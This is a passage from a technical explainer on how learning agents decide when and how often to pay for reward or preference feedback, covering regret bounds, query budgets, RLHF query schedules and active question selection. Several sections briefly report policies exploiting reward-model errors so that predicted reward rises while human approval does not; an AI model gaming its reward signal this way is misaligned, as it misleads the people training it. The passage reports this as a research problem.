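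$$c = \frac{TK}{2n^{3/2}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n = \left(\frac{TK}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

The table shows the result for a million rounds with $K = 1$.

| Query cost | Answers to buy | Spent on answers | Limit on regret from choices | Limit on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 8 | 1,575 | 12,600 | 25,200 | 37,800 |
| 64 | 394 | 25,200 | 50,400 | 75,600 |

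When the price rises eightfold, the agent buys a quarter as many answers and the limit on total regret doubles. Spending on answers always makes up one third of that limit. In a longer task, the agent should buy more answers, but in a smaller share of rounds. With eight million rounds and a price of 1, it should buy about 25,200 answers, or 0.3% of rounds, compared with 0.6% in the shorter task.

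The number of answers does not have to be exact. At a price of 1, buying half as many raises the limit by about 11%, and buying twice as many raises it by about 14%. A rough estimate of the price is therefore often good enough, which helps when converting a labeller's wage into units of reward.

The constant $K$ is harder to estimate and can matter more. For one common optimistic algorithm, Tucker and colleagues use $K = 8\sqrt{k\log(Tk/\delta)}$, where $k$ is the number of options and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With two options, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, $K$ is about 47, and the formula gives about 82,000 answers instead of 6,300. Such constants come from conservative bounds, so the formula can greatly overestimate how many answers the agent needs.

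The assumption about average regret holds for optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling. These methods still cannot determine when to ask, but they can choose actions once the formula has set the number of answers. The assumption does not hold for most algorithms that explore for a while and then commit to one option, because their regret grows differently before and after they commit.

### Why regret grows faster when answers have a price

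In an ordinary bandit problem, a good algorithm's worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{1/2}$. When the agent has to pay for answers, it grows as $T^{2/3}$. If the number of rounds increases a hundredfold, regret grows by a factor of about 10 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

The difference comes from the cost of comparing two options that are almost equally good. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ between their average rewards takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial of the worse option loses only $\Delta$ in reward, so the comparison loses about $1/\Delta$ in total. When each observation costs $c$ regardless of the gap, the comparison costs about $c/\Delta^2$.

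The agent could instead skip the comparison and risk using the worse option throughout, for a regret of $T\Delta$. The hardest case is the gap at which skipping the comparison costs as much as making it:

| | Ordinary bandit | Paid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the better option | $1/\Delta$ | $c/\Delta^2$ |
| Hardest gap | $T^{-1/2}$ | $(c/T)^{1/3}$ |
| Regret at that gap | $T^{1/2}$ | $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
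| Regret for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors.

Tucker and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their proof uses a set of coins in which one lands heads slightly more often than the others. For a million rounds and a query cost of 1, that coin lands heads 50.5% of the time. An agent that makes few queries will often fail to identify it, while one that makes enough queries to identify it will incur too much query cost. The lower bound matches the growth rate of their algorithms, apart from logarithmic factors. A better algorithm could have smaller constants but could not achieve a slower growth rate on every problem.

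Regret can grow much more slowly on easier problems. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies agents that first see some information about the situation, such as who is visiting a website, and can then pay to observe the result of any option, including those they did not choose. If the results can change arbitrarily over time, regret still grows as $T^{2/3}$. If the environment is stable and the best option is better than the others by at least $\Delta$, one of the paper's algorithms has regret that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, because the agent soon becomes confident enough to ask rarely. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the cost of information in the stable case also grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so the advantage disappears when the options are very close.

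### Stopping early on easy problems

The formula for $n$ gives the same number of answers whether the options are nearly equal or far apart. Tucker and colleagues therefore developed two rules that use the answers received so far.

The first rule, Worth-it-Width, keeps track of how much better another option could plausibly be than the one the agent would commit to now. The agent stops asking when it is confident which option is better, or when the largest plausible difference falls below

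$$w = \left(\frac{8c\log(2kT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

With two options, a million rounds, a query cost of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, $w$ is about 0.05. If the options differ by less than that, finding the better one would cost more than using the worse one for the rest of the task.

The second rule, Delta Max Regret, compares the price of the next answer with the amount by which it would lower the limit on future regret. If $\Phi$ is the current limit per round and $\Phi'$ is the limit after one more answer, the agent asks in round $t$ when

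$$(T-t)(\Phi-\Phi') \geq c$$

This avoids the problem with the one-step value of information, because an answer that doesn't change which option the robot ranks highest may still reduce its uncertainty, which lowers the limit.

In simulations with two options, Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and clearly better when the options were close. Neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing cost rule was best in every setting. With the mind-changing rule, the agent stopped querying sooner but was much more likely to settle on the worse option. That mistake did little harm in short tasks with similar options. In longer tasks or with larger gaps between options, Delta Max Regret did better.

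Delta Max Regret can also ask in some situations and not in others. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records from Yahoo!'s front page, where the agent chose an article for each visitor and could query the recorded response at a cost. It performed as well as a model trained on all the data at no query cost. The fixed-number formula did worse because it made more queries than it needed. The records came from real visitors, but nobody answered questions for the experiment, and the researchers chose the query costs of 0.01 and 0.1.

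### Tasks with many states

In most reinforcement learning tasks, an action also affects which state the agent faces next, so the value of an answer depends on which state the question is about.

Some rewards cannot affect any decision. Whatever strategy a chess player follows, the starting position occurs once in every game, so learning its reward cannot improve the strategy. Similarly, a robot that has to cross a room before it can choose between two tables gets the same reward for crossing whichever table it chooses.

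Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the long-Y, a corridor of states that divides at the far end. The agent should ask only about the two end states. Schulze and Evans compare two similar layouts. In Late Fork, the agent passes through several states before its only choice, so it should ask only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each branch leads through a different series of states. The agent should ask about all the rewards after the fork, because they all help determine which branch is better.

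To apply this idea, Krueger and colleagues calculate the value of information separately for each action in each state. They compare an agent that knows the reward with one that does not:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi_{\text{informed}})-V(\pi_{\text{ignorant}})\right]$$

Here $V$ is the total reward that a policy earns in one episode, which is one run through the task, and the average covers all the environments that the agent considers possible. The agent then asks about action $a$ in state $s$ up to

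$$N(s,a)=\frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}$$

times, where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ is now a setting for how readily the agent asks. Suppose that knowing a reward would gain the robot 0.02 per episode. With 1,000 episodes left, a query cost of 2 and $k = 1$, the robot should ask up to ten times. For an unavoidable state, the value of information is zero, so the robot never asks.

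The calculation is approximate. It estimates the value of knowing a reward exactly, whereas a real answer gives one noisy observation. It also treats each reward separately, so it can miss answers that are useful only in combination. For example, an agent might need to learn about two steps of a route before it would switch to a different one.

Krueger and colleagues compared this rule with one that uses simulation to choose a number of queries and applies the same number to every state. In the long-Y, the value-of-information rule did better because it did not ask about the corridor. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward but did worse overall because of its query costs. When each query cost 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the goal was hard to find and the agent's starting beliefs were optimistic. The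 researchers describe these experiments, which all used simulated rewards, as limited.

An agent can learn where its actions lead without incurring the cost of reward queries, so it can sometimes explore the environment first and then query only where the answer matters. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse case, in which the agent sees its reward automatically but incurs a cost to observe its state. Both settings assume that a query always returns an observation, an assumption that researchers drop in monitored decision processes.

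### Searching through possible futures

Schulze and Evans's algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates what might happen after a query. It draws a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and simulates a series of actions in it. At each step, the simulated agent can accept a penalty to observe the reward or continue without observing it. After many simulations, the real agent chooses the action and query decision that together had the highest average result.

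An earlier algorithm, BAMCP, used the same general method but rarely queried the oracle. It finished each simulation with actions that did not use what the simulated answers had revealed, so answers appeared to have no value. The agent then requested no real answers, and the policy that chose those final actions had nothing to learn from. BAMCP++ lets that policy learn during each simulation. It also runs several simulations before comparing asking with not asking, which makes it less likely to reject a query because of a few poor results.

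In a bandit problem with two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result when the task lasted more than 15 rounds. At 12 rounds, it failed to query when it should have. With so few rounds, a query raises net reward only if the agent acts almost perfectly afterwards, and it did so in few of the simulations.

Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ on larger tasks with a version of the mind-changing cost rule and with First-N, which queries each action in each state on the first $N$ visits. The scores below are total rewards minus query costs.

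| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Small Late Fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Small Late Fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Large Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random environments, but its advantage disappeared on longer tasks. The large Early Fork has 250 steps and therefore far more possible futures than the shorter tasks, yet the researchers gave the algorithm the same 200,000 simulations in each case. More computation might have helped, but the method already needed so much that Tucker and colleagues left it out of their own comparison. First-N, a simple method, did well partly because the rewards in these tasks were all similarly noisy. If some had been much noisier than others, querying every action the same number of times would have been a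 poor choice.

### Fixed and growing budgets

Efroni and colleagues use a query budget instead of a query cost, because converting the cost into units of reward is often impractical. An online shop may know that repeated requests for ratings annoy its customers, but it has no obvious way to express that annoyance in terms of sales.

In their model, $B(t)$ is the total number of queries the agent may have made by round $t$, and it never decreases. The simplest approach is to ask whenever the budget allows. This works well if situations arrive at random and the budget schedule does not depend on what happens during training. Otherwise, it can fail badly. Suppose the robot works with glasses and plates, but its budget grows only when it is handling glasses. If it uses each query immediately, it learns nothing about plates. Efroni and colleagues prove that the regret in a problem of this kind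 can be at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

Their solution, confidence-budget matching, saves queries for the options that the agent knows least about. For each option, the agent calculates a confidence interval, the range of average rewards that its answers so far leave plausible. It asks only if

$$\text{width of the interval} \geq \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{B(t)}}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the type of problem. In a bandit problem with $A$ options, this works out roughly to asking about an option only if it has had fewer than $B(t)/A$ answers. With a budget of 700 and seven options, each option can have about 100 answers. If the budget later doubles, the allowance rises to 200.

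Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{AT}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{A}{B(t)}}$$

The first term is the usual regret of a bandit problem, and the second is the regret added by the limited budget. Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the second term, again up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed budget $B$, that term is $T\sqrt{A/B}$, so the agent needs four times as many answers to halve it. The term $TK/\sqrt{n}$ for paid answers shrinks at the same rate.

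The formula also shows the effect of when the budget becomes available. For four options and a million rounds, 10,000 answers give the following values for the second term:

| When the answers become available | Additional regret |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 20,000 |
| 1,000 at the start of every 100,000 rounds | About 32,000 |
| One every 100 rounds | About 40,000 |
| All in the last 10,000 rounds | Almost 1,000,000 |

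Early answers improve more of the agent's later decisions, so a developer who can pay for 10,000 answers may do better to hire more labellers at the beginning than to spread the work evenly. This holds only while the early answers remain relevant, and in a complex task the agent's behaviour may change so much that they no longer apply.

Efroni and colleagues show that, in tasks with many states, an agent with a budget of one reward per episode can achieve the same worst-case rate of learning as by seeing every reward. In a task with 100 steps per episode, that is 1% of the rewards. The guarantee covers the growth rate in small, fully listed sets of states and actions, so the same saving isn't guaranteed for a robot with a camera.

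Two papers from 2026 find the same square-root relationship in other settings. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* considers an agent that chooses among language models and receives feedback in only $m$ of $T$ rounds. The limited feedback multiplies the agent's regret by $\sqrt{T/m}$, so feedback in 1% of rounds leads to ten times the regret. If one model costs twice as much to evaluate as another, the algorithm lets the agent use it twice as many times between evaluations.

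*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a stored set of actions and a budget $B$ for labelling their rewards. If the agent always requests the label that most reduces a fixed measure of uncertainty, the part of the error that depends on labels falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$.

### Answers that name the best action

An oracle that tells the agent what to do can be more useful than one that reports a reward. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, study an agent that sees the reward for each action it takes without having to query for it. In up to $k$ rounds, it can also ask an expert which action is best before it acts. Their example is a platform that usually lets software decide whether a post is harmful but can send a limited number of posts to human reviewers.

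The value of these answers depends on how the rewards vary. If the rewards of different actions vary independently, the regret after $T$ rounds with $k$ queries is roughly the smaller of $T/k$ and $\sqrt{T-k}$. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 without an expert and about 100 with 10,000 queries, or one query per 100 rounds. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

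Most of this gain comes from better actions in the queried rounds, not from learning. The expert names the best action for each of those rounds, which often earns more than the action that is best on average. The algorithm makes all its queries in the first $k$ rounds and leaves them out of its estimates of the average rewards. The gains are large when rewards vary a lot, but an agent can learn the averages quickly without help when rewards vary little.

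When the rewards are correlated, the expert may be almost useless. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct two environments in which different actions are best on average but the expert's answers follow exactly the same pattern. The agent cannot tell from the answers which environment it is in, and the extra reward from following them is too small to make up for this. With 10,000 queries in a million rounds, the regret is still about 995. A developer would need to know something about how the rewards vary before judging how useful the expert's advice is.

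### Asking someone who may be busy

Most of these models assume the answer arrives immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can look for missing information itself or send a question to a person who may be unavailable. For a single task, the best policy sets two limits on the number of failed searches. The agent sends the question when it reaches the first limit, and while it waits, it may keep searching until it reaches the second.

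Either threshold can be the higher one. A successful search saves the fee for a question only if the agent hasn't asked it yet. If the fee is large, the agent should therefore keep searching past the point where it would give up if it had already asked.

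## How the number and schedule of answers affect learning speed

The bandit formulas count only the answers the agent requests. Training a large model also takes practice and computation, so a method that needs few answers can still be slow or expensive.

### Three measures of speed

Researchers can measure how much an agent improves per answer, per environment step (one action and its result), per hour, or per unit of computation. Using less of one of these resources often means using more of another.

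Suppose that each attempt by the table robot takes a minute and that each answer arrives 20 minutes after the question. These invented figures show three ways of reaching the same skill:

| Method | Answers | Attempts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for every answer | 300 | 5,000 | 183 hours |
| Keep practising while waiting | 500 | 8,000 | 133 hours |
| Pause for every answer, then retrain for an hour | 150 | 6,000 | 300 hours |

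Retraining after every answer halves the number of answers needed but adds 117 hours. Training takes the least time if the agent keeps practising while it waits for answers, but it then needs more of them because some are out of date by the time they arrive.

Whether it is worth using more computing to reduce the number of answers depends on the prices of both. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing cost about \$25 and 5,000 human answers cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the answers would have saved about \$18, less than the \$25 cost of doubling the computing. If each answer were a lawyer's comparison costing \$32, 5,000 answers would cost \$160,000, and using much more computing to reduce that number would be worthwhile.

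The number of answers can also be a misleading measure of human time when some answers take longer than others. In the robotics tasks, the reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in this linear range. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had people compare whole attempts, but used less than ten times as much human time.

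Extra computation also brings diminishing returns. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models. In one comparison, the model wrote 16 responses to each training prompt instead of four. The reward model scored them all, so no new answers from an oracle were needed. The average score on five tests rose from 52.3 to 53.0 with a smaller reward model and from 53.5 to 53.6 with a larger one.

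### Why early answers go out of date

An agent can collect answers on one of three schedules. In offline querying, the oracle judges only behaviour from the starting policy, and training begins after all the answers have been collected. In periodic querying, the agent trains for a while, collects a new set of answers about its current behaviour, and trains again. In online querying, the agent asks continually and adjusts after each small batch of answers.

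Offline querying is the easiest to organise, but the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even an unlimited number of early answers may not fix this. A reward model can rarely match a person's judgement everywhere, so training fits it as well as possible to the behaviour in its data. Similarly, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve closely and miss the rest, however many points the stretch contains. Once the policy behaves differently, a different fit would be better. The policy may also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that its predicted reward keeps rising while people like its behaviour no better, or even less.

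New answers would help, but Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model and give more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. For a comparison of responses $a$ and $b$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that a policy produces response $a$. If the new policy is three times as likely to produce $a$ and half as likely to produce $b$, the comparison counts 1.5 times.

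This method outperformed standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new answers. However, it uses more computation, and the weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, so a few old answers can dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below one makes them less extreme but brings back some of the original error. Reweighting also gives the reward model no information about kinds of behaviour that the old policy never showed.

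Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much collecting new answers during training can save in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the starting policy rarely produces the best kind of response, most comparisons provide little information about it. Each update makes such responses more common, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative.

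Reducing the policy's error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers offline in the worst case and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ online, both multiplied by the same factor for the difficulty of the problem. Before that factor is applied, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the offline number from 100 to 10,000 and the online number from 2.3 to 4.6. The proof assumes that the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every batch exceeds a minimum size, which can be very large when the starting policy is poor. Constant updating may not be necessary, because Kim and colleagues also design a way of choosing responses that needs only two rounds of questions.

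Researchers disagree about how well this theory explains actual training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which neither the range nor the quality of offline data convincingly explained why online training did better. It suggests the reason is that offline methods do a poor job of keeping the policy close to its starting point.

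A language model sometimes learns more from comparisons of responses from other sources than from new comparisons of its own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports this result for two models and argues that the better source depends on which of two training stages the model has reached.

### The 2017 study of human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose a schedule between asking everything at the start and asking at a steady rate. In the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the answers before training, from an agent that moved at random. In the Atari games, they collected 500 of the 5,500 answers this way. They then asked less often as training went on, with the rate after $T$ frames of an Atari game roughly proportional to

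$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate therefore falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Over a run of 50 million frames, about 29% of the remaining answers come in the first tenth of training and 4% in the last tenth. The early answers give the agent a usable reward model from the start, and the later ones keep it up to date.

For Atari, the training software also kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not outweigh those about current behaviour. The researchers compared the declining rate of questions with asking only at the start, but not with a steady rate.

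With 700 answers from a simulated oracle, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which receives every reward, on all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400, they did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the reward model rewarded movements that usually lead to high reward. The Atari games needed more answers, and their results varied more. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated answers brought agents close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Space Invaders and Breakout even 5,500 did not.

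Human answers could also reduce the amount of practice an agent needed. In the driving game Enduro, an agent earns points for passing other cars but rarely passes any by acting at random. An agent that people credited for getting closer to passing learned more than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

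The researchers also answered questions themselves to teach behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour. Another agent learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from about 1,300 answers and 4 million frames of play.

### The 2026 Google DeepMind study

Nine years later, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared offline, periodic and online querying on a much larger model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model. They trained it with 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, the model wrote responses and the oracle chose between two of them. The oracle's answers arrived in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches.

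The simulated oracle was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, then picked one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by those scores.

Asghari and colleagues tested four schedules:

| Schedule | Source of the responses | When training uses the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the answers have arrived |
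| Periodic | The latest retrained model | After every 400 batches, or 25,600 answers |
| Online | The current model | After every batch of 64 |
| Online with information-directed exploration | The current model, with an uncertainty estimate choosing each pair | After every batch of 64 |

Under the periodic schedule, the software retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points each time, using all the answers so far. Over a full run, this takes about four and a half times as many training batches as going through the data once. Retraining from scratch after every batch would take more than 1,500 times as many. Online querying avoids this retraining by making small changes to the existing models.

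The online schedules also did more training per answer. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the oracle compared two of them. The reward model then ranked all 16, and the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses as well as the pair the oracle had judged. It also trained on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's scores. By this description, the online schedules generated about 32 responses per answer and the offline schedule about four, so part of the reduction in answers came from extra computation.

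#### Preventing collapse

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then became much worse. Asghari and colleagues could prevent this with smaller updates or by returning to an earlier version of the model, but both gave poorer results than their eventual solution, an "affirmative nudge".

To update the policy, the software takes a pair of responses and multiplies the change in favour of the first by

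$$p-\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the oracle prefers it. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ is the nudge. Suppose that $p$ is 0.8. Without a nudge, the preferred response gets a signal of +0.3 and the other, when the software reverses the pair, gets −0.3. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25.

Training therefore reinforces the policy's own responses slightly more than it discourages them. This may help because making one response less likely makes others more likely, including bad ones that nobody has judged. The experiments show that the imbalance works, but they don't confirm this explanation. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

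#### Measuring the reward model's uncertainty

Information-directed exploration uses an ensemble, a group of models that make separate predictions. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model. They all share the same main network, so together they increase its size by less than 5%. Each combines a part that learns from the answers with a random part that never changes. The random parts make the predictions differ, and training on the answers brings the predictions closer together where there is enough evidence.

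The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. The software sends the oracle the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most. If every network predicts a 50% chance for each response, the variance is zero and the software treats an answer as having little value. If half the networks predict 90% for one response and the other half predict 10% for it, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and an answer would help show which half is right.

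In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Other ways of choosing questions make different trade-offs between uncertainty, variety and the expected effect on the policy.

#### Results and the thousandfold projection

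Asghari and colleagues measured performance on 1,000 new prompts as a win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated oracle prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 answers achieved the same win rate as offline training on 200,000. According to their review, earlier studies of choosing queries for language models had reported two- to fivefold savings.

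The tenfold reduction in answers comes from the whole method, including frequent updates, the nudge, extra generated responses and the choice of pairs. It also depends on how good the offline method was. Offline training that reweighted old answers, as Ackermann and colleagues propose, might have needed fewer than 200,000 answers.

The paper also projects that a million answers would match a billion offline, a thousandfold saving. No experiment used that many answers. The researchers fitted this curve to the win rates they had measured:

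$$w(n)=1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The projection extends the new method's curve to five times the 200,000 available prompts and the offline curve to 5,000 times that number.

Such a long extrapolation is very sensitive to $b$. Under this formula, halving the gap between the current win rate and 100% takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many answers, which is about a million times as many if $b$ is 0.05 and about 100,000 times as many if $b$ is 0.06. When the curve rises slowly, a small error in $b$ can therefore change the projected saving tenfold. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, but in real training it may level off sooner.

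The measured tenfold saving is much stronger evidence than the projection, but it too comes entirely from a simulated oracle. The same oracle supplied the training answers and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would still have scored well. The oracle also chose between responses in the way the reward model assumed, which people may not do. Asghari and colleagues say they do not give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. No independent replication or test with people seems to have appeared by October 2026.

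### Whether more answers keep helping

Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then almost stopped, while its predicted reward kept increasing. The extra prompts provided more practice but no new information about which responses were good. Asghari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that RLHF improves little even with much more preference data, but the result that levelled off came from adding prompts, not preference data.

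Hou and colleagues found that training a reward model on more labelled answers made it better at picking the best of several new solutions. They started with 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of questions and the number of labelled solutions to each. Increasing either number helped, and with 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly as they added questions. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than labelling more solutions to each. The labels marked solutions as correct or incorrect, so human preferences might not produce the same pattern.

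The policy gained less from a better reward model than these tests suggest, and larger policies gained less than smaller ones. With one reward model, RLHF raised the average reasoning score by 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters but only 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Asghari and colleagues trained only a 9-billion-parameter policy, so their tenfold saving may not hold at larger sizes.

Extra prompts can make a policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers increased the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

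Gains also shrink with repeated rounds of new answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds. In each round, a simulated oracle compared responses to 1,000 instructions. Most versions improved little after the third round. The reward model became more accurate with each round, but the policy could still exploit some of the reward model's errors after the last one.

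Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on all the answers so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. This seems to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' decision to drop old answers, but they had thousands in memory at any time, while Wolf and colleagues collected only 1,000 per round. However, keeping every answer makes each round of reward-model training take longer than the last.

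The number of answers in each batch matters mainly when it is very small. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 answers on four simulated robot-arm tasks, using a vision language model as the oracle. Batches of 5 gave the worst results on every task, while the larger sizes performed about equally well. The researchers chose 20, half the batch size of the method they were building on.

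### Online querying with people

Online training usually performs better than offline training but takes more computation and time and is less stable, according to research reviewed in *Humanline* (2025). When the oracle is human, waiting for each batch of answers adds to the time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls requiring human feedback in every round impractical and proposes updating less often to reduce the workload.

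To see how waiting could slow data collection, suppose a comparison takes one minute and people earn \$12 an hour. Offline, 1,000 people could supply 200,000 answers in 3.3 hours for \$40,000. Online, 64 people answering one question each per batch could supply 20,000 answers in 5.2 hours for \$4,000, if everyone took exactly a minute and the model updated instantly.

In practice, each batch lasts as long as its slowest answer. If the slowest answer takes five minutes and everyone else waits on full pay, the same 20,000 answers take 26 hours and cost about \$20,000. Compared with collecting all 200,000 answers offline, the method still needs a tenth as many answers, but it costs half as much instead of a tenth and takes eight times as long. Giving people other work while they wait or updating the model before the slowest answers arrive would reduce the cost.

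Updating sooner can create another problem if the model reacts too strongly to a few answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model may stop producing a promising kind of response after a few unfavourable comparisons. The oracle then no longer sees that kind of response, so the mistake can last for many rounds. Their algorithm adds a bonus for responses unlike those in past comparisons, so the model keeps trying them until it has enough answers to judge them.

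## Choosing which questions to ask, and when

A table robot that has recorded 1,000 clips could ask about 499,500 pairs, so a budget of 700 queries covers about 0.14% of them. It can pick pairs at random, which takes almost no computation and covers many kinds of behaviour. With active selection, the software instead scores the possible questions and sends the oracle the highest-scoring ones. Several scoring methods are in common use, and they can favour quite different questions.

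### Uncertainty and disagreement

The most direct score is the reward model's own uncertainty. For a comparison of two pieces of behaviour, $y_1$ and $y_2$, Liu and colleagues give it as the variance of the predicted difference in reward:

$$A = \mathrm{Var}\left[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\right]$$

Suppose a robot estimates the difference between carrying a cup and dragging it at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the difference between stacking cups and using a tray at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The robot should ask about stacking and trays because the variance of that estimate is higher, at 2.25 compared with 0.04.

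An ordinary neural network predicts a reward without an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds this estimate after training, using the Laplace approximation. The method measures how quickly the network's fit to the answers gets worse as its parameters move away from their best values. If the fit hardly changes, many different parameter values explain the answers about equally well, so the predictions are uncertain. Doing this for a whole language model would take too much memory, so the paper applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters.

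Another approach is to train an ensemble of models and query the oracle where their predictions differ most. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses a simple disagreement score in a system that helps people choose between designs with conflicting aims. If a fraction $p$ of the sampled models ranks option A above option B, the score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. With ten models, a nine-to-one split scores 0.1 and a six-to-four split scores 0.4.

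In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose their comparisons by ensemble disagreement, which made the results worse on some tasks. The Google DeepMind study in the previous section also used an ensemble, but its tenfold saving came from the whole method, not the ensemble alone.

### Information gain and experimental design

An uncertain answer doesn't always teach much. If two clips are identical, the reward model should predict a 50% chance for each, and it will still predict 50% after the oracle answers. Expected information gain avoids this problem by measuring how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the oracle wants:

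$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(\text{beliefs})-\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[H(\text{beliefs after the answer})\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's beliefs are spread. Burnat estimates the gain by simulation:

1. Draw one possible set of preferences from the current beliefs.
2. Simulate how a person with those preferences would answer the question.
3. Update a temporary copy of the beliefs with that answer and record how much the entropy falls.
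4. Repeat many times and take the average.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its owner caring most about speed and caring most about careful handling. That is one bit of uncertainty. The robot could ask the owner to choose between a fast, rough clip and a slow, gentle one. If the owner picks the clip that fits their preference 80% of the time, the answer will raise the probability of one preference to 80%. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits.

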